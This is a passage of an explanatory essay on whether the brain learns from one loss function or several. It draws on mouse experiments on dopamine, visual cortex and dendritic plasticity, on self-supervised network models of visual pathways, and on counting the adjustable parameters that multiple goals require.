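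Recording only single neurons could be misleading here. Food tastes different from water, so under the feature-specific model a neuron whose feature is taste might respond to the swap while other neurons cancel out its response. The experimenter therefore has to record many neurons and also test what the mouse has learned. Hunger and thirst must stay constant throughout, or the two rewards will stop being equal in value. A stronger test would be to silence the neurons that responded to the food, but only during the swap. If those neurons drive learning about food in particular, the mouse should fail to learn that the light predicts food but still learn that the water has gone.

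Separate teaching signals could still feed into one decision. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues consider three ways this might work. The brain might convert the threat into a value and subtract it from the value of the water, as the idea of a common currency would suggest. It might weigh the two differently depending on the situation. Or the tail of the striatum might block the approach whatever the reward, which would suit its fast access to sights and sounds. Varying the amount of water and the size of the monster independently would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the brain subtracts one value from the other, enough water should make up for any monster, and each increase in the monster's size should require a predictable increase in water. If the tail blocks the approach, extra water should make little difference until the tail's response to the monster has faded.

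## Evidence from the cortex: what areas and synapses learn from

The dopamine recordings came mostly from the striatum and midbrain, but the case for many losses depends more on the cortex, where Marblestone and colleagues expect different areas to have different cost functions. Experimenters can't measure a cortical area's loss directly, but they can find out whether its neurons change when there is no reward, and what information reaches individual synapses. Modellers can test whether a single loss is enough to produce areas as specialised as the brain's.

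### Learning to see without reward

In most studies of learning in sensory cortex, animals practise a task for a reward while their neurons change, so the changes seem to result from the task. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, compared mice that learned a task with mice that only saw the same stimuli.

The mice ran on a ball with their heads fixed, surrounded by screens showing virtual corridors 4 metres long. The corridor walls showed patterns cut from photographs, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in the other. One group of mice was thirsty and could get water in one of the two corridors after a sound. Within about two weeks, they were licking in that corridor before the water arrived. A second group ran through the same corridors for a similar time and heard the same sound, but got no water there and were not thirsty.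 A third group saw only striped gratings. Before and after training, the team recorded about 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at once across the primary visual cortex (V1) and the higher visual areas around it.

Zhong and colleagues scored each neuron by the difference between its average activity in the two corridors, divided by the average of its two standard deviations. A neuron that averaged 3 among the leaves and 2 among the circles, with a standard deviation of 3 in both, would score 0.33. They counted a neuron as selective if its score was at least 0.3 in either direction. Each P value in the table is the probability of a change at least as large as the observed one in the share of selective neurons if training had no effect.

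| Region | Rewarded mice (4) | Unrewarded mice (9) | Mice that saw gratings (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Medial areas | 0.007 | 0.0003 | 0.32 |
| Lateral areas | 0.034 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Anterior areas | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.66 |

Many selective neurons appeared in the medial areas, with or without reward. Zhong and colleagues describe the lateral areas as unchanged and the anterior areas as changed only by the task, but their P values are less clear-cut. Twelve tests at a threshold of 0.05 would produce 0.6 false positives on average if there were no real effects, and the team did not correct for this, so the results just under the threshold are weak evidence either way.

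A later stage of the experiment makes the medial result more convincing. The mice saw a second leaf pattern, cut from a different part of the same photograph, which never led to water. The rewarded mice licked at first when they saw it, but stopped after about a week of training. By then, many more neurons in the medial areas responded differently to the two leaf patterns than in mice new to the corridors. The difference was significant in both the rewarded group (P = 0.00001) and the unrewarded group (P = 0.000004), and no other region differed significantly. Neither pattern had ever led to water for the unrewarded mice, so reward could not have caused their neurons to respond differently to the two.

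Only the rewarded mice developed a particular signal in the anterior areas. Some neurons there became active when a mouse entered the rewarded corridor and fell silent when the water came. Their activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick, and in the second leaf corridor it was higher on trials when the mouse licked than on trials when it didn't. This activity therefore seems to track the mouse's expectation of water. The share of such neurons rose with training in the rewarded mice (P = 0.007) but not in the others (P = 0.71).

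The experiment by Zhong and colleagues is better evidence against the idea that one reward signal directs all learning in the cortex than it is for two losses, with medial areas learning from the statistics of images and anterior areas from reward. They suggest only that the anterior signal may help with learning from reward. They did not block it, so it might be a result of learning rather than a cause. A single predictive loss could also produce the whole pattern, because water is one more event to predict, and only the rewarded mice received any.

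The changes without reward were useful for later learning. The team let 11 new mice run through the textured corridors for ten days without reward, then trained them for five days to lick in one corridor. They learned faster than five mice without this experience, with clear differences on the first two days of training (P = 0.005 and 0.006). Seven other mice that had run through corridors with gratings differed from the textured group only on the second day (P = 0.035), and all three groups eventually discriminated well. Some of the advantage therefore came from being used to the virtual corridors, and some probably came from the patterns themselves. This is roughly what Marblestone and colleagues predicted from the shortage of labels: unlabelled experience, which is easy to get, prepares an animal to learn from a few rewards.

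Reward matters more in other parts of the cortex. In *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites* (2024), mice learned to discriminate two directions of whisker movement while researchers imaged the outermost branches of neurons in the cortical area for touch. Those branches became more selective in mice that learned for reward, but not in mice that only felt the same movements repeatedly. Selectivity increased equally for both directions, although only one led to reward. Reward seems to have allowed the learning without determining what the neurons learned. If so, a single loss defined on the sensory input could operate in both areas, with a reward signal switching on learning in one of them.

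### Two rules in one neuron

The neurons in these experiments are mostly pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. They receive input on branches called dendrites. Basal dendrites spread out close to the cell body, while apical dendrites reach towards the surface of the brain. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) watched individual synapses on both kinds of dendrite in the motor cortex of mice.

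Over two weeks, the mice learned to press a lever when they heard a tone, in return for water. The team used one fluorescent sensor to detect glutamate arriving at each synapse and another to detect calcium in the receiving neuron, according to *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds* (Dolan, 2025), a news article based partly on an interview with Wright. The team could therefore compare a synapse's input with the activity of its neighbours and the output of the whole cell.

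Basal synapses strengthened if they were active when the neuron fired, as Hebb's rule requires. Apical synapses strengthened if they were active at the same time as nearby synapses, whether or not the neuron fired, and the ones that strengthened tended to lie in clusters. Firing and local activity often go together, so observation alone could not show which of them the apical synapses depended on. The team then suppressed firing in some of the neurons. This reduced strengthening at the basal synapses but did not affect the apical synapses.

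The result fits poorly with the simplest version of backpropagation in the brain, which uses one formula for every connection to a unit. O'Reilly's theory, which the experiment by Jang and colleagues supports, also proposes a single main rule for the neocortex. His rule depends on calcium, which can enter a branch without the neuron firing, so it could still cover the apical synapses. But the calcium in each branch would then have to carry the right error signal.

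However, a network can use two learning rules to reduce a single loss. In the network with two weights, where u = 2, v = 3 and the target is 4, a learner could adjust u by trial and error and v by gradient descent. Lowering u to 1.99 reduces the loss from 4 to 3.88, so the learner keeps the change. Lowering v by one hundredth of the loss's slope with respect to v then reduces the loss to 3.29. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* (2023) similarly trains a deep network with Hebbian and predictive plasticity combined in one objective.

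Wright and colleagues' two rules may still fail the gradient test that Marblestone and colleagues proposed, which requires any two synapses to influence each other's changes equally. Suppose a neuron sums one apical and one basal input, each with an activity of 1 and a weight of 1, and the basal synapse is Hebbian, so it changes in proportion to the neuron's output. Raising the apical weight to 1.5 raises the output from 2 to 2.5, so the basal synapse changes faster. Raising the basal weight doesn't affect how the apical synapse changes, because that synapse responds only to its neighbours. This pair therefore fails the test, although real neurons are more complicated and both rules could still reduce a single loss.

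Takaki Komiyama, the study's senior researcher, said in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* that the finding changes how researchers should think about credit assignment, because parts of a neuron perform different computations in parallel. Wright told Dolan that it is still unclear why neurons use several rules at once. Each set of branches might have its own objective, but the experiment did not measure objectives. The experiment also covered only one type of neuron in one area, and most of the strengthening happened in the first days of training, so the rules could differ in a practised animal.

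### Opposite signals for neighbouring neurons

Apical dendrites are also a likely place for teaching signals to arrive, since they receive much of the feedback from other areas. Some models of learning, including those in the 2026 review *Local processors*, depend on teaching signals arriving there. Testing this requires knowing what signal each neuron should receive, which a brain–computer interface makes possible, as in the earlier experiments with monkeys.

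Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a brain-computer interface for mice in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, a preprint of work that Nature later published. In each of six mice, they chose eight or ten pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, and split them at random into two equal groups, P+ and P−. The computer subtracted the average activity of the P− group from that of the P+ group and used the result to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. If the mouse turned the stripes to horizontal within 28 seconds, it got sugar water. On the first day, the experimenters set the target at a level that the mouse's ordinary activity would have reached half the time.

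This is a single loss, but the two groups of neurons need opposite instructions. Suppose P+ activity averages 1.0, P− activity averages 0.6 and the difference has to reach 0.9. The difference is 0.4, which is 0.5 too low, so the squared error is 0.25. The slope of the squared error is −1 for P+ activity and +1 for P− activity, so P+ neurons should become more active and P− neurons less active. A single number broadcast to every neuron can't give both instructions directly. According to MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, neuroscientists had doubted that the brain could send signals this specific, because living cells are much less exact than software.

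The researchers imaged each cell's main apical branch at two heights, near the cell body and further up. Events usually occurred at both heights together, but their relative sizes varied. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a line to predict the size of the upper event from the size of the lower one. If the line predicted 5 and the upper event measured 6, the dendrite had amplified the event by 1. This difference, the residual, is uncorrelated with the size of the event near the cell body, so it can carry information that the neuron's output doesn't.

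A computer could use the residuals of all the recorded neurons to tell the two seconds after a success from the two seconds after a failure with 63 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It could also predict success or failure from the two seconds before the outcome with 57 per cent accuracy. These figures are modest, but the signs of the residuals were more striking. The dendrites of P+ neurons amplified events more when the error was falling than when it was rising, and the dendrites of P− neurons did the reverse. The pattern appeared in all six mice, and it remained when the researchers compared only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in the two conditions. A general change in alertness would have affected both groups in the same way, because the P+ and P− neurons were intermingled in the same small patch of cortex.

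Francioni and colleagues then used light to switch on certain inhibitory cells in the outermost layer of the cortex that suppress apical dendrites. Doing this throughout the task abolished the opposite signals in the two groups and disrupted learning. The light also made the neurons less active overall, which could have made the task harder regardless of any teaching signal. To guard against this, the researchers measured baseline activity with the light on and set the target from that.

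The control experiment does not settle whether the signals drive learning. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the dendrites may have been helping the mouse to control the stripes from moment to moment, in which case the light could have impaired learning by disrupting that control. Applying the light only after each trial, when the mouse was no longer controlling the stripes, would help to distinguish these explanations.

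Under backpropagation, P+ neurons would receive a signal to increase their activity whenever the display was short of its target. The dendritic signals instead depended on whether the error was rising or falling. If synapses strengthened whenever a dendrite amplified its input, each rise in error would undo some of the learning from the previous fall. The learning rule would need something more, such as a reward that gives more weight to the moments before a success. Francioni and colleagues also see a possible match with target propagation, an algorithm that gives each neuron a target level of activity instead of an error.

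Whatever the algorithm, the finding concerns credit assignment, because one loss can require many different teaching signals. The changes over 14 days of training are better evidence about the number of losses. The obvious solution was for P+ neurons to become more active and P− neurons less active, but P+ activity stayed about the same while P− activity fell. Other neurons that had started at similar levels of activity fell by an intermediate amount. This pattern would arise if the task pushed P+ neurons up by 1 and P− neurons down by 1, while something else pushed every neuron down by 1. The P+ neurons would then stay level, the P− neurons would fall by 2 and the others would fall by 1. The extra push could be a penalty on energy use, and Francioni and colleagues describe the solution as energy-efficient. But it could also be ordinary adaptation to a familiar task, and even an energy penalty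 could be added to the task error to make a single loss.

Apical dendrites also carry signals of their own in the frontal cortex, where Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, followed neurons as mice learned a task. They found signals in the outermost apical branches that were related to corrective actions and differed from those in the cell bodies. They think these signals might help drive plasticity. However, they did not assign a role to each neuron, so the study can't show whether each neuron received the signal it needed.

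### One predictive loss and two visual pathways

Mammalian visual cortex has two main pathways. The ventral pathway supports recognising objects, and the dorsal pathway supports perceiving motion and guiding movement. Since they do different jobs, they might naturally have different losses. In *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021) tested whether one loss could produce both pathways.

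They trained artificial networks on short videos with contrastive predictive coding, which needs no labels. The network turns each stretch of video into a list of numbers and learns to predict the next list from the earlier ones. One version had a single pathway. The other split into two identical pathways after its first layer and joined them again at the end. Each of the two pathways had half as many channels as the single pathway, so the network's layers were no wider in total.

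To compare the networks with the brain, the researchers used recordings from five visual areas of mice that had watched 30-second films. They divided a film into blocks of 15 frames and measured how similar an area's responses to the two blocks in each pair were. They did the same for each layer of a network, then checked whether the pairs that produced the most similar responses in the brain area also did so in the layer. They reported the agreement as a percentage of the agreement between different mice, since no model can be expected to match a mouse better than another mouse does.

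| Network | Most ventral area | Most dorsal area |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to name objects in photographs | Better than an untrained network | Worse than an untrained network |
| Predicted video, one pathway | Better than the network that named objects | No better than an untrained network |
| Predicted video, two pathways | Slightly worse than with one pathway | Far better than an untrained network |

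Networks trained to give each video clip the correct human-action label matched only the ventral areas. In the predictive network with two pathways, one pathway came to resemble the ventral areas and the other the dorsal areas. The order of the layers also roughly matched the order of the cortical areas. Among the ventral areas, V1 best matched a layer about 41 per cent of the way up the single-pathway network, and the most ventral area best matched one about 61 per cent of the way up.

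Bakhtiari and colleagues attribute the result to competition between features. A network has to ignore an object's movement to represent its shape, and vice versa. In a single pathway, representing shape probably reduces the loss more, so the pathway learns shape rather than movement. Two pathways can represent both. Separate weights resolved the earlier conflict between two losses in much the same way, but here the conflict was between features under a single loss.

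This is good evidence that specialised pathways do not require specialised losses, but weaker evidence that the brain uses only one loss. The two artificial pathways were identical before training, so the loss did not determine which would become dorsal, whereas in animals each anatomical pathway takes on the same role every time. Bakhtiari and Richards (2022) fixed the role of each pathway by first training one to estimate the viewer's own movement, then training both on prediction. They concluded that a shared predictive loss combined with losses for particular pathways could explain how the pathways develop, which is close to what Marblestone and colleagues had proposed.

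Patrick Mineault, who also worked on the 2021 study, led another that supports the same conclusion. According to *STSBench*, a 2026 paper about modelling the dorsal pathway, Mineault and colleagues compared a network that learned to estimate self-motion with one that learned to recognise actions and with a bank of simple motion filters, and concluded that the dorsal pathway is optimised for estimating self-motion. An animal's own brain supplies the teaching signal for this, because it knows roughly what movements it has ordered.

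Other modelling work supports learning without labels in general, but doesn't identify a particular loss. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023) found that networks trained without labels, by contrastive methods, matched mouse visual cortex much better than networks trained with labels. Earlier work in primates had found that the two kinds of network matched about equally well. The mouse result is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' finding that most changes in the medial areas need no reward.

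### When "one objective" has two terms

Researchers divide human visual cortex into three main streams, ventral, dorsal and lateral. In *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, Finzi, Margalit and colleagues (2023) used a very large set of brain scans to test which kind of model best explains these streams. Models trained on the visual behaviour associated with a particular stream predicted the brain responses poorly. A network with a single self-supervised objective predicted them better and also reproduced the separation of the streams across the cortical surface.

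The successful network was topographic. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* describes how modellers build such networks. They give every unit a position on a simulated sheet of cortex before training, then train the network on unlabelled photographs under added pressure for nearby units to respond alike. This pressure stands in for the need to keep wiring short, because neurons that do similar work need to exchange signals and long connections take up space and energy.

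It is debatable whether such a network has one objective. In *A Unifying Principle for the Functional Organization of Visual Cortex*, Margalit, Lee and colleagues attribute the success of the same kind of network to a balance between two objectives: learning useful representations and producing smooth responses across the sheet. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two, and the network fits the human data best when the spatial objective has a suitable weight. Finzi and colleagues' claim that the three streams need only one functional objective is compatible with a second term for wiring.

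The task and spatial terms conflict less than most pairs of goals. If two units exchange all their connections, the network computes the same thing, so the task term does not depend on where each unit sits. To that extent, the spatial term only determines the layout. But it also makes neighbouring units respond alike, and a network whose units are too similar can represent less, so the relative weight of the two terms matters.

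*Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective*, a 2025 preprint, offers a rival explanation that combines the two positions. It tested families of networks against hours of human brain recordings and behaviour. The ability to recognise objects and the ability to recognise motion without help from appearance best explained the visual hierarchy. Both emerged in networks that had learned only to model how the world changes. The preprint also describes these abilities as spread continuously over the cortex rather than divided into separate streams.

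*Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* (Han and Sereno, 2024) likewise reviews evidence that dorsal areas respond to shape and ventral areas to position. If the streams are less separate than textbooks describe, separate losses have less specialisation to explain.

### Faces and objects

The human ventral pathway has small regions that respond mainly to faces, and others that respond mainly to scenes, bodies or written words. One explanation is that each region has its own loss. A face region, for example, might learn to identify people, and a scene region to help with navigation.

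In 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained artificial networks of the same design on either faces or objects. According to *A tale of two lexica*, each network did worse on the task it was not trained on than the network trained for that task, so the features that suit faces evidently differ from those that suit objects. Dobs and colleagues also trained a single network on both tasks, and it developed specialised parts for each, although nobody had built the division into it.

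That network was trained on two tasks with one loss. It learned to recognise 1,714 people's faces and 423 kinds of object, with all 2,137 answers in a single output layer, according to *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, which used it later. The usual loss for such a network is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. Suppose the network is given a photograph of someone's face, and it assigns a total probability of 0.8 to the face answers and half of that, 0.4, to the right person. The loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. This equals −ln 0.8 plus −ln 0.5, or about 0.22 plus 0.69. The first term measures how badly the network detected a face, and the second how badly it identified the person. The same training can therefore be described as minimising one loss or the sum of two.

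The designers still had to choose to give faces 1,714 answers, and a brain would need some equivalent of that choice, but networks trained without labels avoid the problem. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) trained a standard network on photographs to give similar responses to altered versions of the same image and to keep its output dimensions independent of one another. Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words appeared, although the objective included none of these categories. Disabling the units selective for one category impaired recognition of some categories more than others, and which ones depended on the units disabled. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (2026) extends the approach to the finer preferences of the face and scene regions, such as the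 face region's response to cartoon faces and to faces people see in everyday objects.

All these networks learned from photographs that people had taken, often of other people. A newborn has no such collection, but it prefers faces from early on, which Marblestone and colleagues attribute to an innate detector. That preference may be why it sees so many faces. If so, an innate loss could matter a great deal by affecting which data the cortex learns from, even if the cortex learned with one general objective.

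Researchers could distinguish between the remaining accounts of the two pathways by raising young mice in a virtual world where the scenery moves realistically but independently of the mice's own movements. If the cortex learns only by predicting what it will see, the dorsal areas should develop normally, since the artificial network developed its dorsal pathway from videos without moving. If the dorsal areas instead learn by estimating self-motion, the mismatch should impair them but leave the ventral areas largely intact.

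## How many adjustable parameters several goals require

Two losses that conflicted on one weight stopped conflicting when each had its own weight, and the network that predicted video matched both visual pathways only when it had two pathways itself. Both cases suggest that a learner with several goals needs more adjustable parameters than a learner with one goal. Whether it needs more depends on how exactly it has to meet each goal and whether the parameters affect the goals in different ways.

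### Counting equations

A goal with an exact target is an equation in the parameters. For example, the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² is zero only on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the loss (w₁ − w₂ + 1)² is zero only on the line w₁ − w₂ = −1. These lines cross at w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1, so no other setting brings both losses to zero. If the targets are unrelated, each one removes one degree of freedom, so n targets need at least n parameters, and n + 1 parameters leave one degree of freedom.

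Spare parameters can compensate for damage. Suppose a third weight acts on both losses exactly as w₁ does, so that they become (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 1)² and (w₁ − w₂ + w₃ + 1)². Both losses are zero when w₂ is 1 and w₁ and w₃ add up to zero. If damage leaves w₁ stuck at 0.5, the learner can keep both losses at zero by setting w₃ to −0.5. Without the third weight, it would have to compromise, for example by setting w₂ to 1, which makes both losses 0.25. The third weight would not help if w₂ were stuck, because only w₂ raises one sum while lowering the other.

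The number of parameters does not by itself determine whether several goals can all be met. No pair of weights brings both (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² and (w₁ + w₂ + 1)² to zero, since the weights would have to sum to 1 and −1 at once. The same would be true of a thousand weights that affected the losses only through their sum. Conversely, one weight can meet two goals if they agree, as w = 1 does for (w − 1)² and (2w − 2)².

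### A neuron with the right rate and the wrong pattern

The same arithmetic applies inside single neurons. A neuron's electrical behaviour depends on its ion channels, which are pores in the membrane that let particular ions through. Neurons keep their average firing rate near a set point partly by changing how many channels of each type they have. But each type of channel affects several properties, so a change that corrects one can disrupt another.

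Yang, Shakil and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal requirements for a neuron to coregulate many properties*, demonstrated this in a pyramidal neuron from a mouse hippocampus. They ran five trials under each of four conditions, injecting the same irregular current every time. In the first condition, the neuron was in its normal state. In the second, a drug blocked a potassium current called the M-current, and the neuron fired faster. In the other two, the drug stayed on while a computer measured the neuron's voltage and injected the current that a particular set of channels would have carried. One of these virtual currents imitated the missing M-current, and the other imitated the AHP current, a different potassium current that spikes switch on.

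Both virtual currents brought the firing rate back down and reversed the drug's effects on the neuron's voltage and spike size. With the virtual M-current, the spikes were also as irregular as they had been at the start. With the virtual AHP current, they were much more regular, and the neuron often fired at different moments in response to the same input.

All twenty trials came from one neuron, so the statistical tests show that the effect was consistent in that cell, but not how common it is. The experimenters chose the strength of the virtual currents, so the recording doesn't show how a neuron would compensate if left alone. *Heterogeneous off-target impact of ion-channel deletion on intrinsic properties* comes closer to answering that question by simulating 78 hippocampal neurons, each of which adjusted its channels to keep its calcium at a target level. After the modellers deleted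 one type of channel, the neurons returned to their calcium targets by changing other channels, and their electrical properties shifted as a side effect.

### Two channels, then three

Yang and colleagues then built a model neuron with two to four adjustable types of channel and gave it up to three targets: a firing rate of 40 spikes per second, an energy efficiency of 23.5 per cent, and a particular input resistance. Energy efficiency is the minimum sodium required for a spike as a percentage of the sodium that actually enters. Input resistance determines how far the voltage moves when a given current flows in. The researchers tested 10,000 combinations of two channels and 27,000 combinations of three, and looked for the ones that met the targets.

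| Properties at their targets | Two adjustable channels | Three adjustable channels |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | A curve of solutions | A surface of solutions |
| Firing rate and energy efficiency | One point | A curve of solutions |
| Firing rate, energy efficiency and input resistance | No solution | One point |

In the case with no solution, the three curves did cross at a single point when the modellers changed the density of a third channel from 2 to 1.95, but that amounts to adjusting a third parameter. Yang and colleagues conclude that a neuron can regulate n properties robustly only if it can adjust more than n types of channel. Because each channel affects several properties, the properties can share a spare channel. If each channel affected only one property, every property would need its own spare, and n properties would take 2n channels.

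Counting spare parameters in a real neuron is difficult because nobody has a full list of the properties it regulates. Yang and colleagues suggest looking at correlations between channel densities. When the solutions lie on a curve, a change in one channel's density has to go with a particular change in another's, so the two are strongly correlated from cell to cell. In their model, the correlations weakened as more channels became adjustable and strengthened when the neuron had a second property to regulate. Real neurons have correlated channel levels, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that they regulate nearly as many properties as their channels allow. The correlations are not a very reliable guide, however, because in the same simulations they depended on how fast the neuron adjusted each channel relative to the others when there were many spare parameters.

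### Exact targets, tolerances and sums

A neuron with a target of 40 spikes per second doesn't need to hit it exactly. Yang and colleagues' model accepted any rate within 3 spikes per second of the target. If the brain satisfices, as Simon proposed, it would have a tolerance for each of its goals.

Tolerances can let one parameter serve two goals. In the earlier example with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², only w = 0 kept both losses at or below 1. If each loss may be as high as 1.44, any weight from −0.2 to 0.2 works. The same tolerance makes it possible to satisfy the previously impossible pair of losses on w₁ + w₂, because the sum only has to lie in that range.

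A tolerance widens the set of solutions without adding a new direction to it. In the first two-weight example, letting each loss rise to 0.01 turns the single solution into a small diamond centred on w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, extending 0.1 either way along each axis. A learner with w₁ stuck at 0.5 is still outside it. Adding the third weight turned the single solution into an endless line. In Yang and colleagues' model, tolerances also turned a point into a patch, while an extra channel turned it into a long curve.

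A goal can also be a lower limit. In another set of simulations, Yang and colleagues required a fixed firing rate but only a minimum energy efficiency, and let the model neuron adjust three channels by feedback. With a minimum of 22 per cent, the neuron was already efficient enough when it reached the right rate. With a minimum of 27 per cent, it reached the right rate before it was efficient enough, then kept adjusting its channels while holding that rate until it just met the minimum. With a minimum of 30 per cent, no combination of channels met both requirements. The neuron stopped with both properties off target and two of the three channels at zero.

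A learner that minimises a weighted sum always has a solution, because a sum of squared errors has a lowest value however few parameters there are. For the impossible pair, the equally weighted sum is lowest wherever w₁ + w₂ = 0. Both losses are then 1, so the learner has minimised its objective without meeting either goal. We can therefore infer a good deal about how many parameters a brain has if we know that it keeps ten quantities within narrow limits, but nothing if we know only that it optimises ten losses.

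Spare parameters can make it easier to meet several goals when each goal has a tolerance. Schneider, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Biological complexity facilitates tuning of the neuronal parameter space*, modelled granule cells, a type of neuron in the hippocampus, with 5, 9 or 15 types of ion channel. They set the channel densities at random and accepted a cell if nine features of its spikes were all within two standard deviations of the average in real cells. About 0.7 per cent of the random settings passed with 5 channels, 3.3 per cent with 9 and 5.7 per cent with 15. All three models had started from a setting that worked, but when the researchers removed either of two important channels and searched for a new setting, they found one only for the 15-channel model.

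Schneider and colleagues use averages to explain why a cell with more settings to get wrong can still be more likely to work. Suppose a cell works if the average of its settings is within 0.015 of 1, and each setting is a random number between 0 and 2. A cell with one setting works 1.5 per cent of the time, while a cell with eight works nearly 6 per cent of the time, because high and low values tend to cancel. In the modelling, each density was drawn from a range centred on a value that already worked, so cancelling errors brought the cell back to a good state. We can therefore infer little from the percentages about a neuron that starts far from any solution. Some of the nine features, such as the firing rate and the interval between spikes, are also so closely related that together they amount to fewer than nine goals.

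### From channels to synapses

A neuron has perhaps a few dozen kinds of ion channel, but a human brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses. Even if Byrnes is right that the brain has thousands of separate predictors with their own targets, it has billions of synapses per predictor. If each goal were a single equation, the brain would never run short of synapses to adjust.

But a goal such as telling food from poison imposes many equations, because the brain has to get it right in every situation it meets. If a neuron adds up 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its synapse, the synapses have to satisfy one equation for each input pattern that needs an exact output. The neuron can therefore give exact outputs for at most 10,000 unrelated patterns, whether they belong to one goal or ten. The engineer Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that such a neuron can usually handle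 about 20,000 random patterns if the output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold.

The number of losses is therefore a poor guide to the number of synapses a brain needs. One loss that covers a million situations can require more synapses than ten losses that cover a hundred each. A second goal requires no extra synapses if it calls for the same responses as the first. If it calls for a different response to the same input, adding synapses onto the neuron will not help.

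### Many weights through a narrow layer

The arrangement of the synapses also matters. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied linear artificial networks, in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs. The tasks share a middle layer, and each task has its own output weights. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do every task as well as any linear network can, and minimising any weighted sum of the losses achieves this. If the layer is narrower, the tasks compete, and minimising a weighted sum generally cannot reach some of the Pareto-optimal compromises.

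For example, suppose a network has to predict three quantities, the ideal predictions have a correlation of −0.25 with each other, and each loss is 1 if the network learns nothing and 0 if it predicts perfectly. If the network has a single shared unit, each output can only scale or reverse the same signal. A balanced signal gives all three tasks a loss of about 0.64, and no other signal improves one task without harming another. A second signal gives two tasks a loss of 0.375 and leaves the third at 1. With equal weights, the second signal has a lower average loss, 0.58. No other weights select the balanced signal either, because the network can always reach a lower weighted loss by neglecting the task with the smallest weight. With three shared units, all three losses would be zero.

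Hu and colleagues showed that, for a single shared unit, weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal compromise exactly when the signs of some of the ideal predictions can be reversed so that no two are negatively correlated. This is impossible in the example, because reversing one prediction makes two of the correlations positive and leaves the third negative. The chance that random tasks meet the condition shrinks very quickly as the number of tasks grows, because more pairs have to satisfy it.

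Hu and colleagues then tested this on recordings from a robot arm. A network with one shared unit predicted three of the arm's torques, or turning forces, from its position, velocity and acceleration. The network had 24 weights for three tasks, but all the information passed through the one unit. They trained it with 100,000 random weightings of the three losses. The results clustered where the network did well on one or two torques and badly on the rest, and none fell in a large region of balanced compromises. Two algorithms that compare the tasks' gradients, instead of fixing the weighting in advance, found solutions in that region.

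The proofs cover only linear networks whose shared layer has either one unit or one fewer than the number of tasks. Larger networks seem less affected. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the losses matched or beat more complicated methods on popular tests, as long as training included standard stabilising techniques. The two results are compatible if those networks had enough capacity for all their tasks. Kurin and colleagues also measured how well the networks performed, whereas Hu and colleagues asked whether a weighted sum could reach every compromise between tasks.

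It is unclear which case is closer to the brain. An area of cortex has many neurons, but every goal has to share one body, which acts like a narrow layer in a network. An animal that is both hungry and thirsty can walk in only one direction at a time, however many synapses it has.

### Trade-offs that extra parameters don't remove

Physical limits also apply to the shapes of neurons. Pallasdies, Norton and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Optimization*, review evidence that neurons are compromises between goals that no design could fully satisfy at once. Their main example is the branching tree that connects a cell body to its synapses. Shorter branches save material and energy, but more direct paths carry signals faster. Suppose two synapses are each 10 units ahead of the cell body, one 3 units to the left and the other 3 to the right. A shared branch can run straight ahead and then fork.

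| Where the branch forks | Total length | Path to each synapse |
|---|---|---|
| At the cell body | 20.9 | 10.4 |
| After 5 units | 16.7 | 10.8 |
| After 8.3 units | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| After 10 units | 16.0 | 13.0 |

The last design is both longer and slower than the third, so it is not Pareto-optimal. The other three are, and the choice between them depends on how much speed matters. Letting the branches bend or fork again would add parameters without producing a tree that was both shortest and fastest. Pallasdies and colleagues report that Arjun Chandrasekhar and Saket Navlakha found that real trees from several species and brain regions lie close to the best available trade-off between length and delay. Different types of neuron fall at different points along this trade-off, presumably because speed matters more for some than for others.

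Cells in the auditory brainstem that compare when a sound reaches each ear are an extreme case. Remme, Rinzel and Schreiber (2018), in *Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation*, varied the shape and membrane properties of model cells and measured how well they detected coinciding signals and how much energy they used. Real cells resemble the models that detect these signals almost as well as possible and save energy only where doing so reduces performance only slightly, a pattern that Pallasdies and colleagues call "function first, energy second". The cells save energy using the degrees of freedom that their main job leaves free.

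Pallasdies and colleagues also describe a way to count goals from the data. Suppose each goal has one ideal design, and performance falls off evenly with distance from it. With two goals, all Pareto-optimal designs lie on the straight line between the two ideals, just as every weight from −1 to 1 was Pareto-optimal in the one-weight example. With three goals, they fill a triangle. Measurements of how fast and in which direction the worm *C. elegans* moves form a triangle, with corners that correspond to roaming, staying in one area and resting. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off between exploring, exploiting what the worm has found and saving energy.

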